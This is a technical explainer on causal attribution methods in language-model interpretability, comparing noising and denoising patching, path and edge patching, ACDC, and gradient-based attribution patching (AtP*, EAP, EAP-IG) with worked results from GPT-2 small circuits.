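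These differences depend on more than the task. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. When prompts are similar, the component and the bypass usually change little, so the bound allows only a small interaction. This may also explain why Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that effects in their gender-bias prompts were nearly additive.

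Choosing similar prompts reduces the disagreement, but it also narrows what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that swapping the two names throughout an indirect-object prompt finds components that track which name is the answer, but not those that track its position, while changing all the names finds the largest set. They recommend narrow changes partly because denoising usually isn't sensitive enough, and narrow changes make it more sensitive and noising less so. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that the corruption and the direction of patching can each change which circuit a researcher finds in the same model.

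However, a correlation over all heads can be low even when the top of the ranking has not changed. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have little effect on the indirect-object task, and the order among them may be mostly noise. To tell whether the top of the ranking has changed, one has to compare the heads there directly.

### The indirect-object circuit measured again

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts with the ABC corruption. The table gives some results for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, with ranks among all 144 heads in brackets.

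| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
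| 10.7 | copy suppression | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising underrates the heads that write the answer. Head 9.9 has by far the largest PIE but ranks only 12th by NIE. Replacing the output of head 9.6, another of the three name movers, raises the logit difference, so that head even looks harmful. Several backup heads also drop, and head 9.0 falls from 12th by PIE to 128th by NIE.

Denoising has the opposite fault, in that it assigns almost no effect to the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, or to S-inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first by NIE. These heads help the model find the repeated name and avoid it. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name and contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring a signal about where to look doesn't give the model the right name to copy. Restoring a name mover's clean output does, because that output already contains "Mary".

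Only four heads are in the top ten of both rankings. The six heads with the largest PIE are all in layers 9 and 10, while the nine with the largest NIE are in layers 3 to 8. On this task, denoising misses much the same kind of head as direct logit attribution does, and noising misses the kind that ordinary ablation misses.

If we treat the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit as the correct set, the top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of them, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. The two lists together include 23. The other three (10.7, 11.2 and 11.10) have large negative values by both measures, so ranking by absolute value would find them too.

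These ranks come from averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, which is enough to make the averages precise. But the order on a single prompt can be quite different, because for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of PIE across pairs is larger than the average.

The sign of INT may not show whether a head has backups (negative) or depends on other heads (positive). Copy suppression could make the name movers' INT negative even if the model had no backup heads. Copy suppression heads can lower the logit for "Mary" only if the name appears in the text. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain it, so these heads don't oppose a restored name mover, and its PIE is large. On the clean prompt, removing the name mover also removes the suppression it triggered, which makes its NIE small.

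### Interactions within groups

Researchers usually rank components in order to select a set of them, and single scores don't determine what happens when one patches the whole set. Let $Y(C)$ be the logit difference after noising every component in a set $C$. The combined effect is then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T),$$

with one cross-interaction (xINT) for every subset of two or more components. For a pair it is

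$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

A positive xINT means that each component matters more once the other is gone. Its sign is therefore the reverse of INT's for the same gate. The two inputs of an OR gate have an xINT of +1, because removing either one alone has no effect, while removing both destroys the output. The inputs of an AND gate have an xINT of −1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied this to the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Counting layers from zero, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the two layers partly compensate for each other. An earlier analysis of the task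 had not tested them together.

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are harder to find this way. Head 11.2 has an INT of 0.002 and a cross-interaction of 0.008 with name mover 9.9. When all three name movers are patched as one unit, the cross-interaction rises to 0.596, and the head's effect on the answer changes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (about +0.24). Head 10.10 has a clearly negative INT and behaves much like a name mover, but its cross-interaction with the three name movers is −0.015. INT is therefore a poor guide to which heads respond when others are patched.

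A positive cross-interaction does not always mean redundancy, either. S-inhibition head 8.6 and copy suppression head 10.7 have a value of 0.630, but neither is a backup for the other. More likely, the name movers write less of "Mary" without head 8.6, which leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress. Removing head 10.7 then helps the answer less than it would with head 8.6 intact, so the formula gives a positive value. Head 8.6 also has a cross-interaction of −0.503 with induction head 5.5, which it relies on for its input.

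There are too many interactions between heads to measure them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 circuit heads alone form about 67 million subsets of two or more. Testing only pairs would have missed most of what head 11.2 does.

The conditional method of Gong and colleagues, published a month after the paper on interaction, avoids most of this computation. They prove that removing a chosen set changes a head's effect by the sum of the interactions of every order between the head and the set. Measuring this change takes only two runs per head, plus two that all heads share. The method seems weaker outside the name movers. Across four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, its scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

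### Should interaction be removed or reported?

Neither ranking can replace the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified network that how much patching restores and how much ablation destroys depend on different quantities, and that neither effect limits the other without further assumptions. It constructs cases with redundant components in which patching any one of them flips the answer but ablating any one does not. Its ablations are not quite the same as noising, because they remove part of the weights rather than an output on one prompt.

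Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both are additive. This method needs no search over combinations, but it depends on the cutoff for each ranking. If one cutoff is looser than the other, additive connections end up in the wrong class, so they add a score to detect this.

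Sorting components into classes also discards the size of the interaction. The rule would class S-inhibition head 7.9 as additive if applied to the top 26 heads in GPT-2 small, because the head ranks third by NIE and eighth by PIE. Yet its NIE is 0.99 and its PIE is 0.20, so about four-fifths of its noising effect is interaction.

Another option is to average the two directions. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each player its average contribution over all orders in which the players could join. If the only players are the component and the rest of the model, this is

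$$\phi = \tfrac12(\mathrm{NIE}+\mathrm{PIE}) = \mathrm{PIE} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{INT}.$$

If the two patching scores were averaged, name mover 9.9 would score 1.43 and induction head 5.5 would score 0.55, so one ranking would find both. But each input of an OR gate or an AND gate averages 0.5, so the average does not show whether a component is redundant or indispensable.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies Shapley values inside a single attention head. The players are the query, the key and the value, each of which can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt. This gives only eight combinations, so one can calculate each player's share exactly, and the shares add up to the head's total importance. Treating all 144 heads as players would give $2^{144}$ combinations, which one could only sample.

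Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT instead of trying to eliminate it. They cite an epidemiological study that found that drinking alcohol made a stomach infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. A single average effect would hide this important difference. For single components, the case for reporting INT is strong, since computing both NIE and PIE takes only about twice as many runs as computing one ranking and shows where a conclusion depends on the direction of patching.

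Interpreting the numbers is harder, and the evidence for how to do it comes mostly from one circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already removed groups of heads by hand and worked out what each group does, so the 2026 study had labels to compare its values with. The heads in this circuit also fall into fairly distinct groups. Where a function is spread over many components, an interaction could mix several relationships, and most models have no such labels to separate them.

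## How can an effect be traced along one particular path?

In the four-component model, A's total effect of 2.6 doesn't show whether A acts through N, through E or on the output itself. Path patching separates these routes by letting a change in A reach only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to find the indirect-object circuit.

### The procedure

The experiment needs an original prompt, a second prompt, a sender (the component whose output changes) and a receiver (such as the queries of a later head).

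1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Run the original prompt again. Replace the sender's output with its value from the other prompt, and hold every component off the chosen path at its original output.
3. During this run, record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt a last time and change only the receiver's input, to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute.
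5. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

Tracing an effect along one path takes four runs. Holding components fixed in step 2 blocks indirect routes, in which the sender changes an intermediate head that then changes the receiver. Components after the receiver are free to change, so the result covers the direct path from sender to receiver, followed by any route to the output. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the run in step 2 already gives the sender's direct effect.

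When no component may sit between sender and receiver, step 2 needs no run either. The stream is a sum, so one can swap the sender's term in the receiver's input $x$:

$$x \;\to\; x - A(\text{original}) + A(\text{other}).$$

Only the receiver takes the changed stream as input. Researchers call a single connection of this kind an edge, and they call the experiment edge patching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives a general definition of path patching in which the effect of an edge is the output measure on the original run minus the measure after replacing what travels along that edge.

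In the four-component model, A's indirect effect of 2.5 passes along its edge to N, and P's indirect effect of −1.4 passes along its edge to E.

### What counts as a direct path?

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond in step 2. E is an MLP layer, so by their convention the direct effect of P would be 0.6 instead of 2.0. As Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, whether an effect counts as direct or mediated depends on which components are treated as separate nodes. Two papers can therefore report different direct effects for the same head only because they define the nodes differently.

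An attention head also has three inputs (query, key and value), and patching them together can hide effects that appear when they are patched separately, as with the duplicate-token heads that help through the S-inhibition heads' values and hurt through their keys. The experimenter also has to choose the token positions at which to change the sender's output, because a head's query can come from a different position than its keys and values.

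Every head and MLP layer normalises the residual stream before reading it. Wang and colleagues recomputed this normalisation, which lets a sender affect a receiver by rescaling everything else the receiver reads. Freezing the scale instead leaves only the effect of the sender's own vector. For the entropy neurons of GPT-2 small, freezing the scale removes most of the effect on the path to the output.

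### Working back from the logits

To find a whole chain, researchers start with the output as the receiver and test every head as a sender. The heads with large effects become the next receivers. Wang and colleagues searched for the indirect-object circuit this way, taking the replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names and averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs.

| Receiver | Input | Where the sender writes | Heads found |
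|---|---|---|---|
| Output | final stream | "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; with the opposite sign, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name movers | queries | "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads | values | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads | keys | second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Induction heads | keys | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

Path patching found no significant senders to the queries of the S-inhibition heads or the induction heads, so those branches ended there. Path patching shows only that a head matters along a path, so Wang and colleagues needed other tests to find out what it does. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's matrices and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

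They did not search the branches through the name movers' values or keys. They skipped the values because these heads seemed simply to copy what they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. The second argument does not apply to the second "John", whose key could carry the information that the name is repeated.

### Nodes, edges and paths

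The backward search takes little compute. Each step needs at most two runs per head, or 288 for 144 heads, plus two stored runs shared by all steps. Together, the five steps in the table and the two that found nothing need fewer than 2,000 runs per prompt pair.

Testing every edge takes more computation but remains possible. In GPT-2 small, there are 66 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one. Each pair of layers has 12 × 12 pairs of heads, and each receiving head has three inputs, which makes 28,512 edges between heads. Edges involving the MLP layers, the embedding and the output bring the total to 32,491.

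In each layer, a path from the embedding to the output can skip the heads or enter one of 12 heads through one of its three inputs, which gives 37 options. It can then pass through the MLP layer or skip it, which doubles the number of options to 74.

| | Heads only | With MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 144 | 156 |
| Edges, including embedding and output | 29,089 | 32,491 |
| Paths from embedding to output | $37^{12} \approx 6.6\times10^{18}$ | $74^{12} \approx 2.7\times10^{22}$ |

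At 1,000 runs per second, one run per edge would take about half a minute for a prompt pair, while one run per path would take about 200 million years, even counting only paths through attention heads. These counts ignore token positions, which multiply the number of paths further. The backward search avoids this by following only the branches with large effects, so it can miss a path whose last link looks weak.

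### Testing a set of paths at once

Researchers can test a hypothesis about many paths without testing each one separately. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a hypothesis as a set of paths that supposedly matter. The researchers feed the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to all the others, then check how much the output changes.

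To do this they rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream:

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

If all four places receive the same prompt, this is the ordinary network. Changing only $x_3$ tests the path through both layers, and $f_1$ then receives the same swapped input as in the edge formula. A hypothesis's unexplained effect is the average change in output under that hypothesis. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the change in output when no path gets the original prompt.

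Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers, with eight heads per layer. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model should predict "athan". In the standard account, a previous-token head marks "athan" as following "N", and an induction head attends to the marked token and copies it. They measured how much the loss on each token of ordinary web text changed when the two induction heads received the original prompt only along the hypothesized paths.

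| Paths that keep the original prompt | Explained |
|---|---|
| Current token into queries, copied token into values, previous-token head into keys | 28.2% |
| Also through any first-layer head, from the same token (for keys, the preceding one) | 48.6% |
| Also from a window of three recent tokens into queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also from the copied token into the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The standard account is correct about some of the connections but explains little more than a quarter of what these heads do. The last row covers a different behaviour, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Head 1.5 also makes tokens more likely because they appeared earlier, whether or not the preceding words match. Before they added the paths for parroting, the hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on uncommon repeated tokens.

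A set of paths that explains a high proportion of an effect is sufficient to produce most of it, but may be incomplete. If several identical components decide the answer by majority vote, any set that contains a majority of them explains the whole effect, and adding the rest doesn't raise the proportion explained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that 8 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small account for 98% of the effect on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", but this doesn't show that the other 136 heads play no part.

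### Automated pruning of edges

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the values of the incoming edges one by one with their values from the other prompt, and measures how much further each replacement moves the output distribution from the full model's. This distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the increase is below a threshold, the replacement is permanent. The edges that keep their original values form the circuit.

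On the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in theirs. To compare ACDC with manual work more generally, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of a published circuit from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation and about 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on "greater-than".

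These scores depend heavily on the set-up. When the algorithm optimised each task's own measure instead of the KL divergence, they fell to 0.59 and 0.46. When it used the KL divergence but replaced values with zeros instead of values from another prompt, the indirect-object score was 0.54. But for two tiny models built to run a known algorithm, using zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, while using values from another prompt did poorly. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who found them by hand may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

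ACDC tends to miss heads that lower the right answer's logit. Cutting such a head raises the logit difference, so ACDC discards it when the goal is to keep the logit difference high. The KL divergence counts any departure from the full model, but even with this metric, ACDC kept the copy suppression heads only at very small thresholds. Keeping every edge that changes the logit difference in either direction did not solve the problem, and it did worse than the signed version on the indirect-object task.

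The order of the tests can also matter, because ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost others. If two edges form an OR gate, ACDC removes the one it tests first, and the other then looks indispensable. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order changed the result.

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) instead automated the backward search over heads. A head becomes a receiver in the next round if its effect is at least a set number of standard deviations from the average, with a stricter cutoff for early layers. To reduce the number of runs, they first discard heads that seem unimportant based on their weights and on how their activations change between the two prompts. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, this cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation by 60% to 93%.

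Andersen and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from the full search. The agreement between them shows that the shortcut is safe, but it doesn't show that the full search finds the right heads. In GPT-2 small, one set of heads chosen by pruning alone completed Python documentation better than the path-patching circuit, although it lacked some of that circuit's heads. More than one set of heads can therefore pass as the circuit for a task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by putting thirteen discovery algorithms into one library with shared tests and baselines.

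### Position-aware circuits

The indirect-object circuit includes 26 heads, or 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position. Automatic methods such as ACDC usually keep or cut an edge at all positions together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that this causes. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total effect near zero, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

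To measure the first error, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task twice, once letting opposite signs cancel across positions and once not. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when one ranking was repeated on different subsets of the data. A similar test of the second error gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

Haklay and colleagues' method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions, one for each key, value or query that a head uses. When prompts differ in length, the fifth token of one may not correspond to the fifth token of another, so they divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another, for example, are both labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels.

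In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits matched the full model's predicted token as often as ordinary circuits did, with far fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit that needs an edge at one position has to include it at every position. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out much natural text. The edge scores are estimated from gradients rather than measured by patching each edge separately.

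### Mixed inputs and effects that do not add up

An edge patch gives the receiver a residual stream that probably no prompt would produce. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers' queries combined the S-inhibition heads' output from a sentence about three other people with everything else from the sentence about Mary and John. The receiver may respond to such a mixture in a way it never does on real text.

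Using similar prompts makes the mixture less strange. On the prompts about an organisation's estimate, GPT-2 small continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, while giving the head an input with a different number resulted in 88.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model recognise that the preceding token is a number, and that noise destroys this information while a different number preserves it. They also recommend using the same alternative prompt for all the paths in a test. If a later component averages the outputs of three components that compute the same thing, taking those outputs from three different prompts would produce an average that doesn't occur on any of the prompts.

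Using the same prompt also lets effects along different paths cancel. For example, the effects through P's edges to the output and to E partly cancel, so a hypothesis that leaves out both edges loses only 0.6.

The effects of patching different paths separately may not sum to the effect of patching them together, for the same reason as with components. Suppose one early head controls where a late head attends and another supplies the content it copies. The late head puts a weight of 0.9 on content that would add 4.0 to the logit difference at full weight, so it contributes 3.6. Patching the query edge lowers the weight to 0.1, which has an effect of 3.2. Patching the value edge reduces the content to zero, which has an effect of 3.6. These effects sum to 6.8, but patching both edges together has an effect of only 3.6, the late head's entire contribution.

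## Can total effects be estimated without a separate run for each component?

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and token position. Gradients can estimate all of these total effects at once, provided the rest of the model responds roughly linearly to each replacement.

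### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the separate runs with a first-order Taylor expansion. Let $d(\tilde c_k)$ be the logit difference when component $k$ writes $\tilde c_k$ instead of $c_k$ and everything later recomputes. For a small change,

$$d(\tilde c_k) \approx d(c_k) + (\tilde c_k - c_k)\cdot g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial d}{\partial c_k},$$

and therefore

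$$\text{total effect} = d(c_k) - d(\tilde c_k) \approx (c_k - \tilde c_k)\cdot g_k .$$

The two outputs come from one forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. The gradients come from a single backward pass, because backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes $g_k$ for every component as it works from the output back to the input. Each component's estimate then takes one multiplication and sum.

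A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates the speed-up at about 30,000 times. Exact patching can narrow this gap by patching whole layers first and then splitting only the important ones.

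A layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores do not add up across layers, for the same reason that total effects do not.

The formula above estimates the effect of noising. The estimate for denoising, which Nanda mostly used, multiplies the same difference by the gradient from the corrupted run. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives a mix of interaction and curvature along the component's own change, so it does not measure interaction alone.

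### Why the gradient includes indirect routes

With the final scale held fixed, the chain rule gives

$$g_k = v + \sum_{j>k}\left(\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial c_k}\right)^{\!\top} v ,$$

where each derivative includes everything that happens between $k$ and $j$. Multiplying the first term by $c_k - \tilde c_k$ gives the direct effect exactly. The other terms estimate the indirect effect by predicting how each later component would respond. DLA is what remains if one blocks the gradient at every later component and uses zero as the replacement. A component at an earlier token position has no direct term, but its gradient can still be large because later heads attend to that position.

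In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write the gradient as a sum over paths from a component to the output. At each later layer, a path either passes through the layer or skips it, so a component with 20 later layers has $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. Backpropagation computes the sum without listing the paths.

In the four-component model, E always removes 70% of what P writes, so the gradient gives P a score of $2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6$, its exact total effect. A's score depends on how N falls from 3.0 to 0.5 as A's output shrinks. If N falls linearly, attribution patching gives the correct 2.6. If N stays at 3.0 until A's output has halved, N's slope at A's actual output is zero and A scores 0.1, the same as its DLA.

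Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, which later layers use much like a second embedding.

Normalisation explains part of the failure on the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues consider a model that only divides a vector by its length. If the original vector is $(1,0)$ and the replacement is $(0,1)$, the true output is $(0,1)$, but the linear estimate gives $(1,1)$. Freezing the scale gives the right output here because the two vectors have the same length. But for small changes, freezing usually makes the estimate worse, so it suits replacing a whole residual stream better than replacing a single head.

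### Saturated attention

Attention weights near 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the attention scores. Suppose a late head contributes 4 times its attention weight on "Mary", and only two positions compete for its attention. On the clean prompt, "Mary" leads by 6 in attention score and has a weight of 0.998. A query from the corrupted prompt would put "Mary" 2 behind, with a weight of 0.119. The true effect of patching the query is $4 \times 0.878 \approx 3.5$. But at a lead of 6, the weight changes by only 0.0025 per unit of score, so attribution patching estimates the effect of this 8-unit drop as $4 \times 0.0025 \times 8 \approx 0.08$.

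Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run both prompts and store the clean keys, the clean attention weights and the corrupted queries.
2. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and recompute the attention weights.
3. Subtract the new weights from the clean ones, and multiply the differences by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the weights.

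In symbols, the corrected estimate for a query is

$$(a - a')\cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial a},$$

with $a$ for the clean weights and $a'$ for the recomputed ones. In the example, this gives 3.5.

Keys take more work because each key affects every later position that might attend to it. Replacing one key changes one score per query, so one has to recompute the weights for each query and add up the results. A naive implementation needs computation that grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that the weights on all other positions keep their proportions to one another. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

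On a factual prompt pair in Pythia-12B, the uncorrected method wrongly ranked many queries and keys low that changed attention weights considerably. This correction accounted for most of the improvement. The problem may be smaller for other kinds of patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole state, so most of that effect did not depend on the weights changing.

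### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.9, for a total effect of 0.1. The gradient gives the direct effect exactly when the final scale is held fixed, but it only approximates the indirect effect.

| Error in the indirect part | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.90 | 0.10 |
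| 10% too small | −1.71 | 0.29 |
| 5.3% too large | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% too large | −2.09 | −0.09 |

A 10% error in one term can nearly triple the score or reverse its sign. Attribution patching is therefore least stable for the components that DLA overrates most, which are those whose output later components almost completely erase. It is also unstable for heads with strong backups.

The correction that Kramár and colleagues propose, GradDrop, works as follows:

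1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, which removes every path that passes through it.
2. Calculate attribution scores for all components with this modified gradient.
3. Repeat for each of the model's $L$ layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of each component's $L$ scores and divide by $L-1$.

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping a component's own layer makes that component's score zero. The method needs $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results.

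Suppose the component above is in a 20-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. If an error has reduced its ordinary score to zero, dropping that later layer still gives 2.0, and the GradDrop score is $2.0/19 \approx 0.11$. But if the ordinary estimate is correct, GradDrop gives $(18\times0.1+2.0)/19 = 0.2$, twice the true total effect. GradDrop keeps such a component from disappearing from a ranking, but its score doesn't estimate the total effect or show whether that effect is positive or negative.

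To check that cancellation had caused the neurons to be missed, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst cases that GradDrop corrected. In two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

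### Does AtP\* find the right components?

Kramár and colleagues use the name AtP\* for attribution patching with both corrections. They rank components by their estimated effects, then run exact patching on them in that order. They measured how many forward passes it took to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. A perfect ranking would take $K$ passes.

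The AtP\* paper reports tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ranking either neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. It compares attribution patching with patching components in random order and with three methods that patch many components together to find which groups matter. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of these, and AtP\* improved on it further. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

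GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to occur on particular pairs. For such averages, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons. On the indirect-object task, AtP\* did notably worse at ranking components by denoising than by noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

These tests support using AtP\* to decide what to patch, but they do not measure how close its estimated effects are to the true ones. They also do not count false positives, which exact patching then removes. False negatives are a bigger worry, since nobody patches a component with a low score. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random sets of the remaining components and compare the average effects of sets with and without a given component. This puts a statistical upper limit on the effect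 of any component the ranking missed. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could miss a component whose importance appears only when another specific component is removed.

### Estimating edges

The same idea works for the connections in path patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $w$ as

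$$(c_u - \tilde c_u)\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_w},$$

where $x_w$ is the receiver's input. They rank edges by the absolute value of this score and keep the highest ones as the circuit. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything needed for all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

The dot products between senders and receivers take little compute at this size, but their number grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the dot products can take more compute than the passes through the model, especially if every neuron is a separate component. They leave GradDrop out of their version for edges, partly because effects that would cancel in a component's total score appear separately on its outgoing edges.

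Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact edge patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The agreement was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. For the edges with the most extreme scores, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating from the gradient at the clean value therefore overestimates the total change.

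Even so, EAP recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore poor evidence that the estimated effects are accurate. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence, the measure with which ACDC did best. On the clean run, the divergence between the model's output and itself is zero. This is its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero, and every edge gets a score of zero.

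### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

To avoid zero gradients, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. The combination, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings step by step from the corrupted prompt $\tilde e$ to the clean prompt $e$. With $T$ steps, the score is

$$(c_u-\tilde c_u)\cdot\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_w}\right|_{\tilde e+\frac{i-0.5}{T}(e-\tilde e)} .$$

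*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses this version, which takes gradients at the midpoint of each step, whereas the original takes them at the end. Using midpoints reduces the error of the average from order $1/T$ to $1/T^2$. Both versions need $T$ forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the benefit as correcting underestimates where the output measure is locally flat on the clean prompt.

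More steps do not necessarily bring EAP-IG closer to exact noising, because moving the embeddings changes every component at once. For example, an AND gate can be modeled as the product of two signals, both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The gradient for the first signal is the value of the second, which rises from 0 to 1 as the embeddings move from corrupted to clean. This gradient averages 0.5, while noising the first signal gives an effect of 1 and denoising it gives 0. Each signal in an OR gate also scores 0.5. In both cases EAP-IG gives the average of the noising and denoising effects, which is the two-player Shapley value described above.

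One can also correct the curvature of each component separately. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of attribution patching into a quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. In the signs used here,

$$\text{total effect} = \Delta\cdot g_k - \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \Delta = c_k-\tilde c_k,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the component's output. One does not need the whole matrix, only its product with $\Delta$, which takes roughly one more gradient calculation. But each component has its own $\Delta$. Computing the product for all components together would mix in the interactions between them, so correcting every component exactly means giving up much of the speed.

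The correction works for gentle curves but not for saturation. In the attention example, the curvature at the clean end is almost as small as the slope, so the quadratic term raises the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.39, far below 3.5.

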